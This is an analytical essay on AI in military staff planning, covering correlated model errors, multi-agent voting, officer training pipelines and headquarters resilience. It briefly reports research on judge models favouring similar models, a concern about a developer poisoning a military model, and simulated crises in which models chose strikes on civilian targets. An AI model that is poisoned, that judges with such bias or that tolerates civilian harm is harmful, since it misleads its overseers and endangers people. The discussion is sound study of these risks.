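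In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 small models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers, about 350 from each model on each question. A model's answers to the same question varied little, and about 91 per cent of the variance in its errors came from errors it repeated every time. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7 per cent. Independent, unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent.

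All 15 models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so switching between them would not have removed that bias. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no leading commercial models and turned off the modes that let models reason at length. Newer models would probably make smaller errors, but asking the same model again would still be a poor way to check its answer.

A shared model also changes how failures are spread across an army. Suppose ten brigades each plan a crossing, and each plan has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fatal mistake. On average, one crossing fails. If the brigades' mistakes are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one crossing fails, but only a one in ten billion chance that all ten do. If all ten brigades use one model and their plans always share its mistakes, there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten crossings fail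 and a 90 per cent chance that none do.

The shared model is better if the operation needs all ten crossings to succeed. It is much worse if the army could cope with losing one or two crossings but not all ten. An enemy with a similar model may also be able to predict the plans.

A model's tolerance for risk would spread in the same way. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These are older models in a simplified game, so the figures don't predict what a military version would do. But an army that gave every headquarters the same model would also give them all the same tolerance for civilian harm.

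Deliberate tampering would spread too. Defense One reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said his main concern about Anthropic's models was that military users might rely too much on one untrustworthy tool, which a rogue developer could poison. The Pentagon has since worked to replace Anthropic's products, but moving everyone to another single model would leave the same weakness.

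### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

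A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two.

Comparing the models' rate of shared mistakes with chance somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also often choose the same one. But this doesn't explain why more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, size and design. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but checking it against a second new model is less likely to expose those that remain.

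Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which resembles an army whose headquarters each choose their own software. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews at all, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random. Some of them may have deserved their low rankings. But if one model wrongly ranked an applicant low, the others were likely to do the same.

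Correlated mistakes also make one model a weaker reviewer of another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the answer key. Agreement alone does not show that two models are alike, because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how much more the models agreed than their accuracy would predict:

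similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The judge models gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Real differences in quality explained some of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent correct. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

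If a model drafts a crossing plan based on a wrong assumption about how tanks use fuel, a second model with the same assumption will probably approve the plan. The logistics captain could then get confident answers from two AI agents that are wrong for the same reason.

An intelligence officer has to judge what will happen next, which is different from answering exam questions with known answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, though Spiro puts the figure at 1.3.

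Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the comparison may not be fair. If two careful forecasters both give an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, both are off by 70 percentage points, even if neither misunderstood anything. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore comes from how unpredictable the events were.

Courses of action are different again, because a brigade can usually cross a river in more than one sensible way. The danger is that several models suggest much the same plan. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82,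 while randomly paired answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those scores overstate the problem, because two answers to the same request naturally share a subject and vocabulary. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two answers expressed clearly different ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller but real effect remains.

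Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most participants had used a language model to write them.

Their own results suggest a planner should still be careful. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor for thousands of years, so the models may be copying human habits. But if a staff asks for three crossing plans, and each has an 80.5 per cent chance of using the most common idea, there is about a 50 per cent chance that all three will use it.

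### Would more agents help?

Giving a headquarters several AI agents does not help much if they all run on the same model. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let agents see their teammates' answers and revise their own twice. In teams of five, the differences between answers shrank by 93 per cent. But the team's error was only 2.1 per cent lower than a single agent's, and the team used fifteen times as much computing. Agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved about as much. An officer who sees five agents agree after a debate should therefore not count them as five confirmations. Making the models' answers more random changed the error by about 1 per cent at most.

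A headquarters could also give each agent a persona, such as a cautious engineer or an aggressive enemy commander. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested a similar idea on competition mathematics problems, with a model attempting each problem several times and the most common answer winning. If the correlation between errors is 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent votes. Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, was meant to reduce the correlation but didn't help.

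Personas may change a model's wording more than its ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers varied much more on the study's main measures. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance. A persona might still be useful in a war game, where an agent told to play the enemy may raise questions the planners forgot to ask, though that is a different benefit from an independent estimate.

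Using models from different companies works better, but the choice of companies matters. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament and looked for the best combination of five forecasts. It had two forecasts from a model specially trained for the task and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two were nearly interchangeable.

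Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, so it helped mainly by making different mistakes. The same can happen with people. Suppose a crossing will take 28 hours and two officers estimate 20 and 22. Their average is 21, seven hours short. If the second officer says 34 instead, that estimate is still off by six hours, but the average becomes 27, only one hour short.

The evidence for this team is thin. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, give no margins of error. They also used the same 113 questions to choose the best of 101 possible teams and to report its score, so it would probably do slightly worse on new questions.

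Mixing models can also bring in weaker ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that combining five similarly accurate models reduced error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams that each used only one of them. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of their most accurate model.

When models vote, the right answer can even lose. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though some of those answers may have been guesses. Models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote the ones that were right.

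If a headquarters counts models' votes, it should not let several versions of one model outvote all the others. *Hidden Clones* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, proposes one vote for each family of related models. This matters only when some families have more members than others. It might be better to send disagreements to an officer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise recommends examining the agents' reasoning instead of just counting their answers.

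Even that will miss some mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 test questions, out of more than 12,000, that none of the 37 models it examined answered correctly. No way of combining the models' answers could have helped with those 160, though current models would probably do better and some of the questions may have been faulty.

The most promising remedy is to give agents different information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that giving each agent its own share of the evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. It also reports that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

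Staff sections already work much like this. One agent could read fuel records, another maintenance reports and a third the engineers' survey of the river, and their conclusions could then differ for real reasons. The competing agent teams in CSIS's Relational staff would need differences like these to offer a commander true alternatives. But someone still has to combine the facts, which groups of people often do badly.

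### Officers share mistakes too

The correlation of 0.2 between the twelve officers was an assumption, and it could be much higher in a real staff. Most US Army majors have studied the same staff college curriculum, and the whole staff works from the same manuals. This helps them plan quickly together, but it can make them overlook the same things. A captain's superiors write the evaluations that affect promotion, so a captain who privately disagrees with the colonel about the plan may still agree in public.

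Other parts of staff life make officers' errors more independent. The engineer, the intelligence officer and the logistics captain have different training, talk to different people every day, and receive reports the others may never read. Cutting or merging sections could remove some of these differences, even if the remaining officers are individually better.

People's estimates also become more alike when they can see each other's. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and his colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland several times. Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. Something similar may have happened before Arnhem, when 1st Airborne's intelligence summary became more optimistic after one officer visited the headquarters in Belgium.

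In 2017, Joshua Becker and his colleagues found that discussion improved a group's average estimate when everyone had equal influence, but when one person was at the centre of the network, the result depended heavily on that person's accuracy. A headquarters already has a commander at its centre, and a model that every officer consults would be a second centre.

Officers who use the same model could therefore think less independently even if no posts are cut. Defense One describes an Air Force Research Laboratory paper that warns that language models could make their users think more alike. Morteza Dehghani, who helped write it, adds that the models' prose hides clues about who wrote a document. A commander might read twelve estimates without realising that one model had written most of them.

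It is less clear how often people adopt a model's errors. Spiro looked at 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but that could be because both were moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. Its forecasters were also unusually skilled, so officers might behave differently.

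The models may also have learned their mistakes from people. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT's launch, people and models overestimated the chances of events in much the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. For technology questions, both were about 25 percentage points too high. The comparison covers only five subjects, so it is only suggestive. But if a military model learns from the army's own manuals and past plans, it could confirm the assumptions that a staff most needs to question.

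### Officers first, then the model

An army can combine the officers' estimates with the model's. Suppose the average of the twelve officers' estimates is typically off by 2.1 hours and the model's estimate is typically off by 2 hours. If their errors are independent, the average of the two is typically off by 1.4 hours. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that average is typically off by about 1.8 hours, which is still better than either alone.

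To get most of this benefit, the officers need to think first, as Wilcox and Metcalf recommend, and write down their estimates before they see the model's answer. This keeps the model from pulling all twelve estimates in the same direction. Each officer could write a number and a one-line reason, and the executive officer could then look into any large gap. If everyone did this at once, it would take about ten minutes of a twelve-hour planning period. The commander should also speak last, for the same reason.

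Seeing the model's answer first is not always harmful. The survey of AI forecasting describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the assistant's instructions made it overconfident. The study doesn't show why, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better by writing their own forecasts first. An army could test this cheaply by giving two groups of officers the same planning problem and varying only the point at which they see the model's answer.

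Combining officers' estimates with a model's also gives some support for a smaller staff. Under the same assumptions, three officers plus an independent model are typically off by about 1.7 hours, less than twelve officers without the model. Adding the other nine officers to the combination reduces the error by only about a quarter of an hour.

Adding officers does little to catch more flaws if they all miss the same ones. If each officer independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, three officers catch it 66 per cent of the time and twelve catch it 99 per cent of the time. But if half of all flaws are invisible to everyone with the same training, and each officer still notices 30 per cent of flaws overall, three officers catch 47 per cent and twelve catch 50 per cent. Adding one outsider who notices 30 per cent of the flaws the three officers cannot see would then help far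 more than adding nine colleagues with the same training.

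## Where will senior planners come from if junior posts disappear?

Armies promote almost all their senior officers from within, so senior planners would have to come from a smaller group of captains. Three experienced officers with a good model may produce better estimates than twelve without one, but those three learned their work in junior posts that a smaller staff might not have. The shortage would appear about a decade after the cut. Its severity would depend on how much officers learned in the lost posts and whether armies can teach the same things in another way. Little direct evidence exists on either question, so most of the argument relies on studies of civilians.

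### How an officer learns to plan

A US Army officer usually starts by leading a platoon. A typical officer becomes a captain four years after commissioning and a major roughly six years after that, according to the Modern War Institute. Captains take a course of several months that covers the seven-step planning process, and many then join a battalion or brigade staff while they wait to command a company. That staff job is often their first real planning post.

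Majors go on to staff college, and a small number stay for a second year at the School of Advanced Military Studies, which trains planners for divisions and corps. Majors also spend a year or more as planners, or as operations or executive officers in a battalion or brigade. The most successful later command battalions as lieutenant colonels, and some become colonels who command brigades or run the staffs of larger headquarters.

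This timetable leaves little spare time. The Modern War Institute article describes an AI scholarship programme for lieutenants and junior captains, and warns that it competes for time with the schooling, key posts and evaluations they need for promotion to major. A captain who missed a first staff post would find it just as hard to fit one in later.

### What criticism teaches

A course can teach a captain what belongs in a running estimate, but captains find out which mistakes they tend to make by writing estimates and having someone criticise their work.

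Suppose that, a year before the river crossing, the logistics captain wrote a fuel estimate for an exercise and forgot the fuel vehicles would burn while queuing for the bridge. The major asked how long the last vehicle would wait. The bridge passed 100 vehicles an hour, so the last of 800 would wait almost eight hours. The captain corrected the estimate and has checked for queues ever since. An AI agent might have included the queue from the start, giving the brigade a better estimate that day. But the captain might never have learned why queues matter, and might not notice if another agent left one out.

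The captain also learned who keeps the fuel records, which figures are usually out of date and how to defend a number to a colonel. These lessons depend on a senior officer taking the time to point out mistakes. Champion advises staff officers to check an AI system's work as they would a junior officer's, and to coach the system as they would a human teammate. This should improve the work, but it does not help to train a future major, as correcting a captain does.

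### Forty posts and three planners

Suppose a division has 40 junior staff posts and each captain stays for two years, so 20 captains finish each year. If the army needs three senior planners from each year's group, it can select the best 15 per cent. If the division cuts the posts to 10, only five captains finish each year, and the army has to select 60 per cent of them to get three planners.

| | Junior posts | Captains finishing each year | Still serving at selection | Share the army must select |
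|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 40 | 20 | 20 | 15% |
| After the cut | 10 | 5 | 5 | 60% |
| After the cut, with one-year tours | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30% |
| Before the cut, if half resign | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30% |
| After the cut, if half resign | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | More than 100% |

The first two rows don't account for anyone leaving the army. If half the captains resign before selection, the smaller staff can't produce three senior planners. One-year tours would double the number of captains who pass through, but each would get half the practice.

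Choosing from a smaller group also lowers the standard. If ability follows a bell curve and the army can measure it perfectly, the average ability of the best three of 20 captains exceeds that of 93 per cent of all captains. For the best three of five, the figure is 71 per cent. But military evaluations are imperfect, and if their correlation with real ability is 0.5, the figures fall to 77 and 61 per cent. The smaller group then lowers the standard by less, because selection was less effective to begin with.

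The example leaves out officers who learn to plan elsewhere, such as on battalion staffs. It also treats every post as equally useful training and assumes that the army still needs three new senior planners a year. If a smaller staff needs only one a year, the army can choose one from five, which is almost as selective as before. However, the plan in War on the Rocks would mainly cut the people who produce information and keep the experienced officers who can challenge that information. The army might then need as many senior planners as before but have fewer candidates.

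Cutting too many junior staff posts would be hard to correct because the shortage of senior planners would appear only years later. A captain who misses a staff post in 2027 might have become a lieutenant colonel in the late 2030s. If the army noticed the shortage then and restored the posts, it would wait about another decade for the new captains to reach that rank.

### The hollow headquarters

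Emelia Probasco, whose study of Maven is the source of the comparison between 20 people and 2,000, wrote about the wider problem in Foreign Affairs in August 2026. According to CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), her essay examines how the Pentagon's addition of more capable AI systems to operations and training could affect decision-making and human judgement.

A headquarters could keep all its staff and produce more documents than before, yet still become hollow in this sense because fewer of its captains learned to analyse a problem. According to an article on The Cove, when officers rely on AI to frame problems and generate options, their skill gradually shifts from thinking to supervising outputs.

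A second danger of cutting posts is that the expected time savings may not be real. American officials have announced large savings without measuring how much work headquarters did before and after. An army that removed 30 junior posts because of those announcements could lose the training those posts provide and still have most of the work to do. If the savings were real, it would still lose the training, but its officers would have time to replace it.

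### Skills that fade and skills that never form

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied endoscopists in Poland who had begun to use AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites the result as a measured harm of relying on AI.

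The study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors were already experienced, so the closest military equivalent is a major who once wrote good estimates but now misses errors after months of reading estimates written by software. An army can't assume a loss of the same size, because finding a growth on a screen is a quick visual task, while planning a river crossing takes hours of reasoning.

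A captain who relies on AI may never learn to write an estimate. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied this problem in programmers, who completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to Anthropic, which published the results, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

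The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The Decoder reports that the group without AI ran into more errors, and that this apparently helped them understand the main concepts. The captain learned about queues in much the same way. But the experiment covered a single short task, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month's practice.

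How people used the assistant also mattered. Yao notes that programmers who asked it for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. The programmers chose how to use it, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions. A school experiment that Yao describes gives stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the design of the tool. Access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised pupils' practice grades in mathematics by 48 per cent but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades.

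Patent lawyers probably resemble staff officers more than schoolchildren do, because they write documents that an opponent will attack. In a three-month experiment with practising lawyers, also described by Yao, AI improved the drafts they wrote with it. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than a control group. The juniors showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers suggest that AI helped some juniors learn faster but did the work that others would have learned from. If captains responded the same way, an army's average scores could look fine while a substantial minority of its future majors fell behind.

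Yao's own study covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After the release of ChatGPT, most users with more of these signs improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in the signs was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of roughly 6 per cent of the average gain.

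The association was smaller, and could have been due to chance, among users who had entered elite contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. In one of these contests, recent entrants whose practice had moved further towards the signs of AI use tended to score higher, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise rather than to avoid practising.

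An army could copy the qualifying round by giving captains a planning problem to solve without AI before selecting them for senior planning posts. The test would identify who had learned to plan, but it would not teach the others. With 20 candidates for three posts, the army could reject those who had relied on the software instead of thinking for themselves and still fill every post, but with five candidates it could reject only two.

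*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why AI's wider effect on learning remains uncertain. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover millions of people but don't show what they learn. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale. The Pentagon has the same gap, because it counts GenAI.mil users but has published nothing on how well they plan without it.

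### Young workers outside the army

Organisations may already be hiring fewer beginners. *AI Impact on the Army Officer Corps* (2026), by the Washington policy group SCSP, cites a 2025 Stanford study that found that employment fell 13 per cent among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

The cause is harder to establish than the fall. AI may be doing work that employers used to give to beginners. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic slowed their recruitment at about the time ChatGPT appeared. A hiring freeze affects young people first even if AI plays no part, because experienced workers already have jobs. SCSP points out that AI can also increase demand for some workers by making them more productive, so exposure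 to AI alone does not predict job losses.

These figures are weak evidence of how many captains an army will have, because a company can stop hiring beginners within weeks, whereas an army sets its posts in an authorisation document and plans its officer intake years ahead. The figures do show that a shortage of training posts can develop without anyone planning it, if each employer expects to find experienced people elsewhere.

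### How much junior work is worth keeping?

Much of junior officers' staff work probably teaches them little about planning. Champion's officers spend their evenings on meeting notes, summaries and slides, and they probably learn little from making more slides after the first ten. If 30 of the division's 40 junior posts consist mainly of such work, only about 10 are training posts, and the division would lose few future planners by abolishing the other 30.

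Relieving captains of this work could even increase the supply of senior planners. SCSP suggests that a lighter administrative burden could reduce burnout and keep more junior officers in the army. In the earlier example, five captains finish each year after the cut and half resign, which leaves 2.5. If only a quarter resigned, 3.75 would remain, just enough to fill the three senior posts but with almost no choice of candidates. However, SCSP's estimate that current AI tools could affect 25 per cent of an infantry officer's work is weak evidence, because it relies on surveys of only 19 infantry officers recruited through LinkedIn.

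Three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe a promising division of labour between officers and software. During an exercise in Louisiana, the lead planner explained a defensive operation aloud for 20 minutes, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. Software also listed the tasks in the division's order and kept the timelines consistent. The planner, the operations officer and the commander worked out the courses of action at the map themselves. The brigade produced three full orders, each in about 23 hours.

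The software made serious mistakes, including wrong unit names, invented control measures and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught them, which the captains attribute to training and discipline. But the section chiefs had presumably learned to plan before AI did the drafting, so we can't tell from the exercise whether officers who start with the software will be as good at finding its mistakes. Some tedious work may also teach more than it seems to, because a captain who has to find every task in a long order by hand has to read the order.

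Which posts an army cuts therefore matters as much as how many. An army that cuts everyone who produces information would abolish both the slide-maker's post and the fuel planner's. It could instead have software make the slides and let the fuel planner keep writing estimates, but this would save fewer posts.

### Practice without a staff post

Simulation could replace some of the lost practice. A captain who takes part in four full planning cycles a year on a staff gets eight in a two-year tour. One simulated cycle a month would give 24 in the same time. Large planning exercises are hard to arrange partly because somebody has to play the headquarters above the students. A language model played that role in the staff college exercise and removed much of the burden, as the organiser explains in Small Wars Journal.

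The Council on Geostrategy's *Technology's integration in the British Armed Forces* (2026) describes AI producing combat scenarios, adapting lessons to each student and assessing leaders at each level of command. It also warns of cultural resistance and a shortage of qualified people. Military Times reports that simulation operations is among the officer specialties the US Army is shrinking, so the Army may have a similar shortage.

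A planning simulator could train captains the way chess computers train players, if the captains had to write a plan before the software attacked it. Yao cites research showing that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer took the place of an opponent, so the players still had to choose their own moves, and contests banned outside help.

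Chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner. A military simulator might reward a plan that exploits errors in its model, and captains who all trained on it would learn the same bad habit. A simulator also can't easily reproduce the sergeant who knows about the broken tankers or the colonel who doesn't want to hear about them. Simulation can therefore probably replace practice in calculating and comparing plans better than it can replace practice in finding facts and getting people to listen.

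An AI tutor is more likely to work if it withholds the answer. In the Louisiana exercise, the brigade's executive officer had AI generate questions that the staff had to answer, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main force broke through 30 minutes early. Canter cites research finding that AI improves efficiency most among less experienced and less skilled employees. The officers with the most to learn may therefore be the most tempted to ask for the finished estimate, especially late at night with an order due.

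The habit may also start before officers join. *AI and Critical Thinking* (Hoffman, 2026) connects the problem to today's undergraduates, some of whom will become officers. If they arrive with less practice in analysing problems, they will have more to learn in their first staff post.

### Can an army recruit colonels?

An army that stops training junior planners can't hire senior ones from competitors, as a company can try to do. It can recall retired officers or employ them as contractors, but they also learned on earlier staffs, so there would eventually be fewer of them.

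Armies sometimes bring in senior officers from outside for their technical skills. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that in June 2025 the US Army directly commissioned several technology executives, from companies including Meta and Palantir, as lieutenant colonels. They may know far more about AI than a career officer does, but that does not qualify them to plan a division's river crossing.

The more practical alternative is to draw planners from other specialties within the army. Military Times reports that leaders want officers to be able to change specialties earlier or later than the usual timetable allows. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the example of battalion commanders who were told it was too late to move to another job. If three such officers a year joined the five captains who finish junior posts after the cut, the army could choose three from eight candidates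 (38 per cent) instead of three from five (60 per cent). Those without staff experience would still need practice and criticism first, and would compete with the captains for the 10 remaining junior posts.

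## Can a small, AI-dependent headquarters work when it is cut off?

A small headquarters can probably keep planning without a connection for some hours if it has its own AI model, recent data and practice in working by hand. How well it copes depends on what has failed. A model in the command post still works when the satellite link is down, but it is little use if its data are false or the only officer who understands fuel is dead.

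| Failure | Does a model in the command post still work? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed radio links | Yes, with ageing data | Cable, couriers or other frequencies |
| Lost satellite service | Yes, with ageing data | A link that doesn't depend on the same provider |
| Destroyed or overloaded data centre | Yes, if the data are there too | Copies in distant places |
| Withdrawal of a supplier | Only if the army may still use the model | A replacement that staff have already tested |
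| Corrupted or spoofed data | Yes, but it gives wrong answers | Checks from a separate source |
| Loss of key people | Yes, but fewer people can judge its answers | A second expert or a stand-in at another site |

### Broken links

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver is listening to. Its effect depends on power and distance. A headquarters may restore the link by changing frequency, moving its antenna behind a hill or laying cable. Watling and Reynolds estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, partly because of jamming. Both sides have since used drones that trail 10 kilometres or more of fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. A command post can also use cable, as long as it stays in one place.

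Satellite links are harder to jam but can fail everywhere at once. According to Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025), Ukrainian forces rely on thousands of Starlink terminals, partly because they have resisted jamming. In July 2025 the service went down along the whole front for two and a half hours. According to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025), Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that units flew combat missions without video and used attack drones for reconnaissance.

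Russia did not cause the outage, which a Starlink vice president blamed on a failure of the company's internal software (Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*). Service along the front later failed again and began to return after about half an hour, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*.

In both cases the headquarters needed a radio, a cable or another company's satellites. A second Starlink terminal would not have helped. Two and a half hours is about a fifth of the brigade's planning time in the river-crossing example. Officers with a paper map and their own estimates could keep working during the outage, but officers who had left the estimates to an agent on a distant server would have to wait or start again.

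### When the data centre is the target

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS divides each region into zones so that if one fails, the others keep running. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

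The American military runs some of its work on Amazon Web Services (AWS), including some intelligence work with Anthropic's model Claude. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on Amazon's data centre in Bahrain was meant to identify the site's role in supporting enemy military activity. AWS declined to comment, and nobody has publicly established whether the strikes affected American military computing, but they did stop civilian services such as banking and payments. Kahn also notes that an attacker may not need to hit the servers, since losing enough of the exposed cooling equipment can shut a data centre down.

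A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. In September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the zones in the Emirates. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread across more zones than the system's redundancy could withstand. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some using backups. Three copies of a staff's data in three nearby buildings are therefore much less safe than two copies on different continents.

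A strike can also overload the data centres it misses. Suppose three data-centre zones each run at half capacity, then two fail and all their work moves to the third. The third now receives 150 per cent of what it can handle. If it can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive, 3,000 are queued after an hour, and a new request waits half an hour. The operator can put a division in combat ahead of an office writing its annual report, but only if someone has set those priorities in advance.

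### When the supplier goes

The Pentagon removed one of its main AI suppliers in 2026. It wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on contract limits on mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing out the company's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

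The change took at least seven months. On 10 September Emil Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department later announced that it had stopped using all Anthropic products. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran.

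Two courts have reached different results because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a judge in California found one designation to be unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the upheld designation defines the risk more broadly and, on the court's reading, requires no hostile intent.

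The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts for now, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case.

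The case shows how slowly a large organisation changes models. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He also said that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, so a staff forced to switch may not end up with a worse tool. But Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play". A headquarters that has built its agents and checks around one model has to test them again with the next. A brigade with 12 hours to plan has no time for that, so the replacement has to be on its computers already.

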